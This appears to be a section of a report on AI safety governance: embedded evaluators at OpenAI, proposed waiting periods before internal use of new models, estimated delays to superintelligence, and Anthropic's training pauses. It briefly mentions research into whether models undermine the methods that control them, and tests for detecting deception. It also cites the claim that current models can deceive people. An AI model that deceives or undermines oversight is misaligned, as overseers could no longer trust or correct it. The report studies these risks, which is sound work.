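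OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control.

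Four months is a big change for Apollo Research, which had less than two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch. It is also longer than the ten weeks OpenAI typically leaves between flagship models, so the team may be able to follow a problem from one model to the next. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. The results could remain useful as long as OpenAI keeps using those tests.

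Critics say OpenAI gives its evaluators much less access than it promised. In September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the pilot didn't meet that pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported similar complaints from safety researchers. OpenAI says the programme fulfils a different promise, which it made in an agreement between AI companies and the White House.

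Embedded evaluators may also be too close to the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. One of OpenAI's evaluators is Goodfire, which OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

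Gyges's point about power is the hardest to answer without a law, because a company that can end the arrangement at any time can do so when the findings are inconvenient. Publicity offers some protection. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so outsiders could at least learn if Apollo had lacked the access it needed.

Publication could still be slow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a flaw attackers could exploit, but if the repair takes two months, the model may no longer be the flagship when the public learns of the flaw.

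### Waiting before internal use

A waiting period prevents a company from using a finished model for certain purposes until a fixed time has passed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five main elements. One would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It applies after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

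annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a broader restriction, in which the company could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing during the wait. It would work like this:

1. The company saves a checkpoint and sends an independent auditor its hash, a short code that identifies the exact version.
2. The company tests that checkpoint for a minimum period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. It may continue training the model in the meantime.
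3. When the period ends, staff can use the checkpoint for other work.

In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example to help stop another model that was already causing damage.

The hash prevents a company from testing one version and using another. A company also couldn't avoid the rule by splitting a large improvement into ten small ones, because a model family has to wait as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. But the company would make the first judgement about what "substantially" means.

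annawang chose not to stop training during the wait, because companies might then save fewer checkpoints for testing. They could also build up a stock of improved methods and apply them all at once when training resumed.

### How much delay would a wait cause?

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of Amodei's proposals using a model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human abilities.

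| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 100 days, and each one makes research 25% faster than the last. If the company uses a new model immediately, it does 125 units of research in the next 100 days. If it waits 60 days, it does 60 units at the old speed and 50 at the new one, a total of 110, or 12% less. If each model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would reduce the total from 200 to 140, or 30%. A wait therefore slows progress more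 as AI does more of the research, which may be why the estimated delays are longer for later milestones.

The first two columns are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland also assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, and calls this assumption generous. A rule that covers only major new models would probably cause less delay.

These figures are estimates of delay, not of how much safer AI would become. A company could use an extra two months to find a serious fault, or it could run the same tests and wait. Amodei has written that an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is only about a third of a year. Lifland thinks even longer delays would be needed and recommends pausing AI research and development while trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

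### Pauses in training and release

Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to make the model's weights harder to steal and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed enough by January.

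Some reports described this as a delayed release, but Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough. It had also limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the company had earlier held back Mythos for four months for safety reasons (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

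The six-week pretraining delay probably slows progress very little. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although the true figure may be slightly higher. Other research continues during the delay, so when training starts in January the company can use better methods than it had in November. By this estimate, a 14-day wait for every new model would have a larger effect.

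The delay could still help safety work if the staff who do it get more time or more colleagues. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical employees, with no end date, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

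Moving staff to safety work may matter more than delaying the launch, because the new staff will still be there after January. The move also makes it harder to tell from the delay whether the release schedule was holding safety work back. If Anthropic publishes more long studies in 2027, we won't know whether the extra time or the extra people led to them.

By contrast, OpenAI paused training for two weeks in 2026 in reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. But he also sees a strong reason to keep training smarter models quickly, since people will need them for defence.

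### What if competitors don't wait?

A company that waits alone may lose its lead. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because the top American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a company is three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay could erase almost half its lead.

The loss may be smaller than that. If Lifland's estimate is right, the pretraining delay barely changes when capabilities arrive. Anthropic's shares also closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders always want the fastest possible release.

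Competition can also weaken rules that a company has already adopted. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, and Google DeepMind's later framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could lead companies to lower their standards together. Each company could justify weaker safeguards by citing its competitors', even if none of them wanted this result.

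*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pause certain work. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related research, and everyone would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. This would remove the advantage of ignoring another company's warning, but it requires rivals to share bad news quickly and trust each other to stop. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

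A law could impose the same wait on every company in a country, but foreign companies could continue. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland also supports precautions but thinks the lead is far too short for the years of slowdown that would make the risk very small.

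### What would testers do with the extra time?

Extra time helps little if nobody knows what to test. Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act independently or deceive people in any significant way. Today's models do both, so researchers have real examples of the behaviour that worries them.

But they may still lack good tests, as METR did when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol. annawang adds that some problems take longer to appear in more capable models, including problems involving large groups of agents, very long tasks or memory that persists between sessions. A 10-day wait could end before such a problem appeared.

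Preparation determines how much a team can do in the time it gets. For example, a 90-day wait would be long enough to run a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' and leave about a month to analyse the results. But the organisers would need to have recruited the participants and booked the laboratory before the model was ready.
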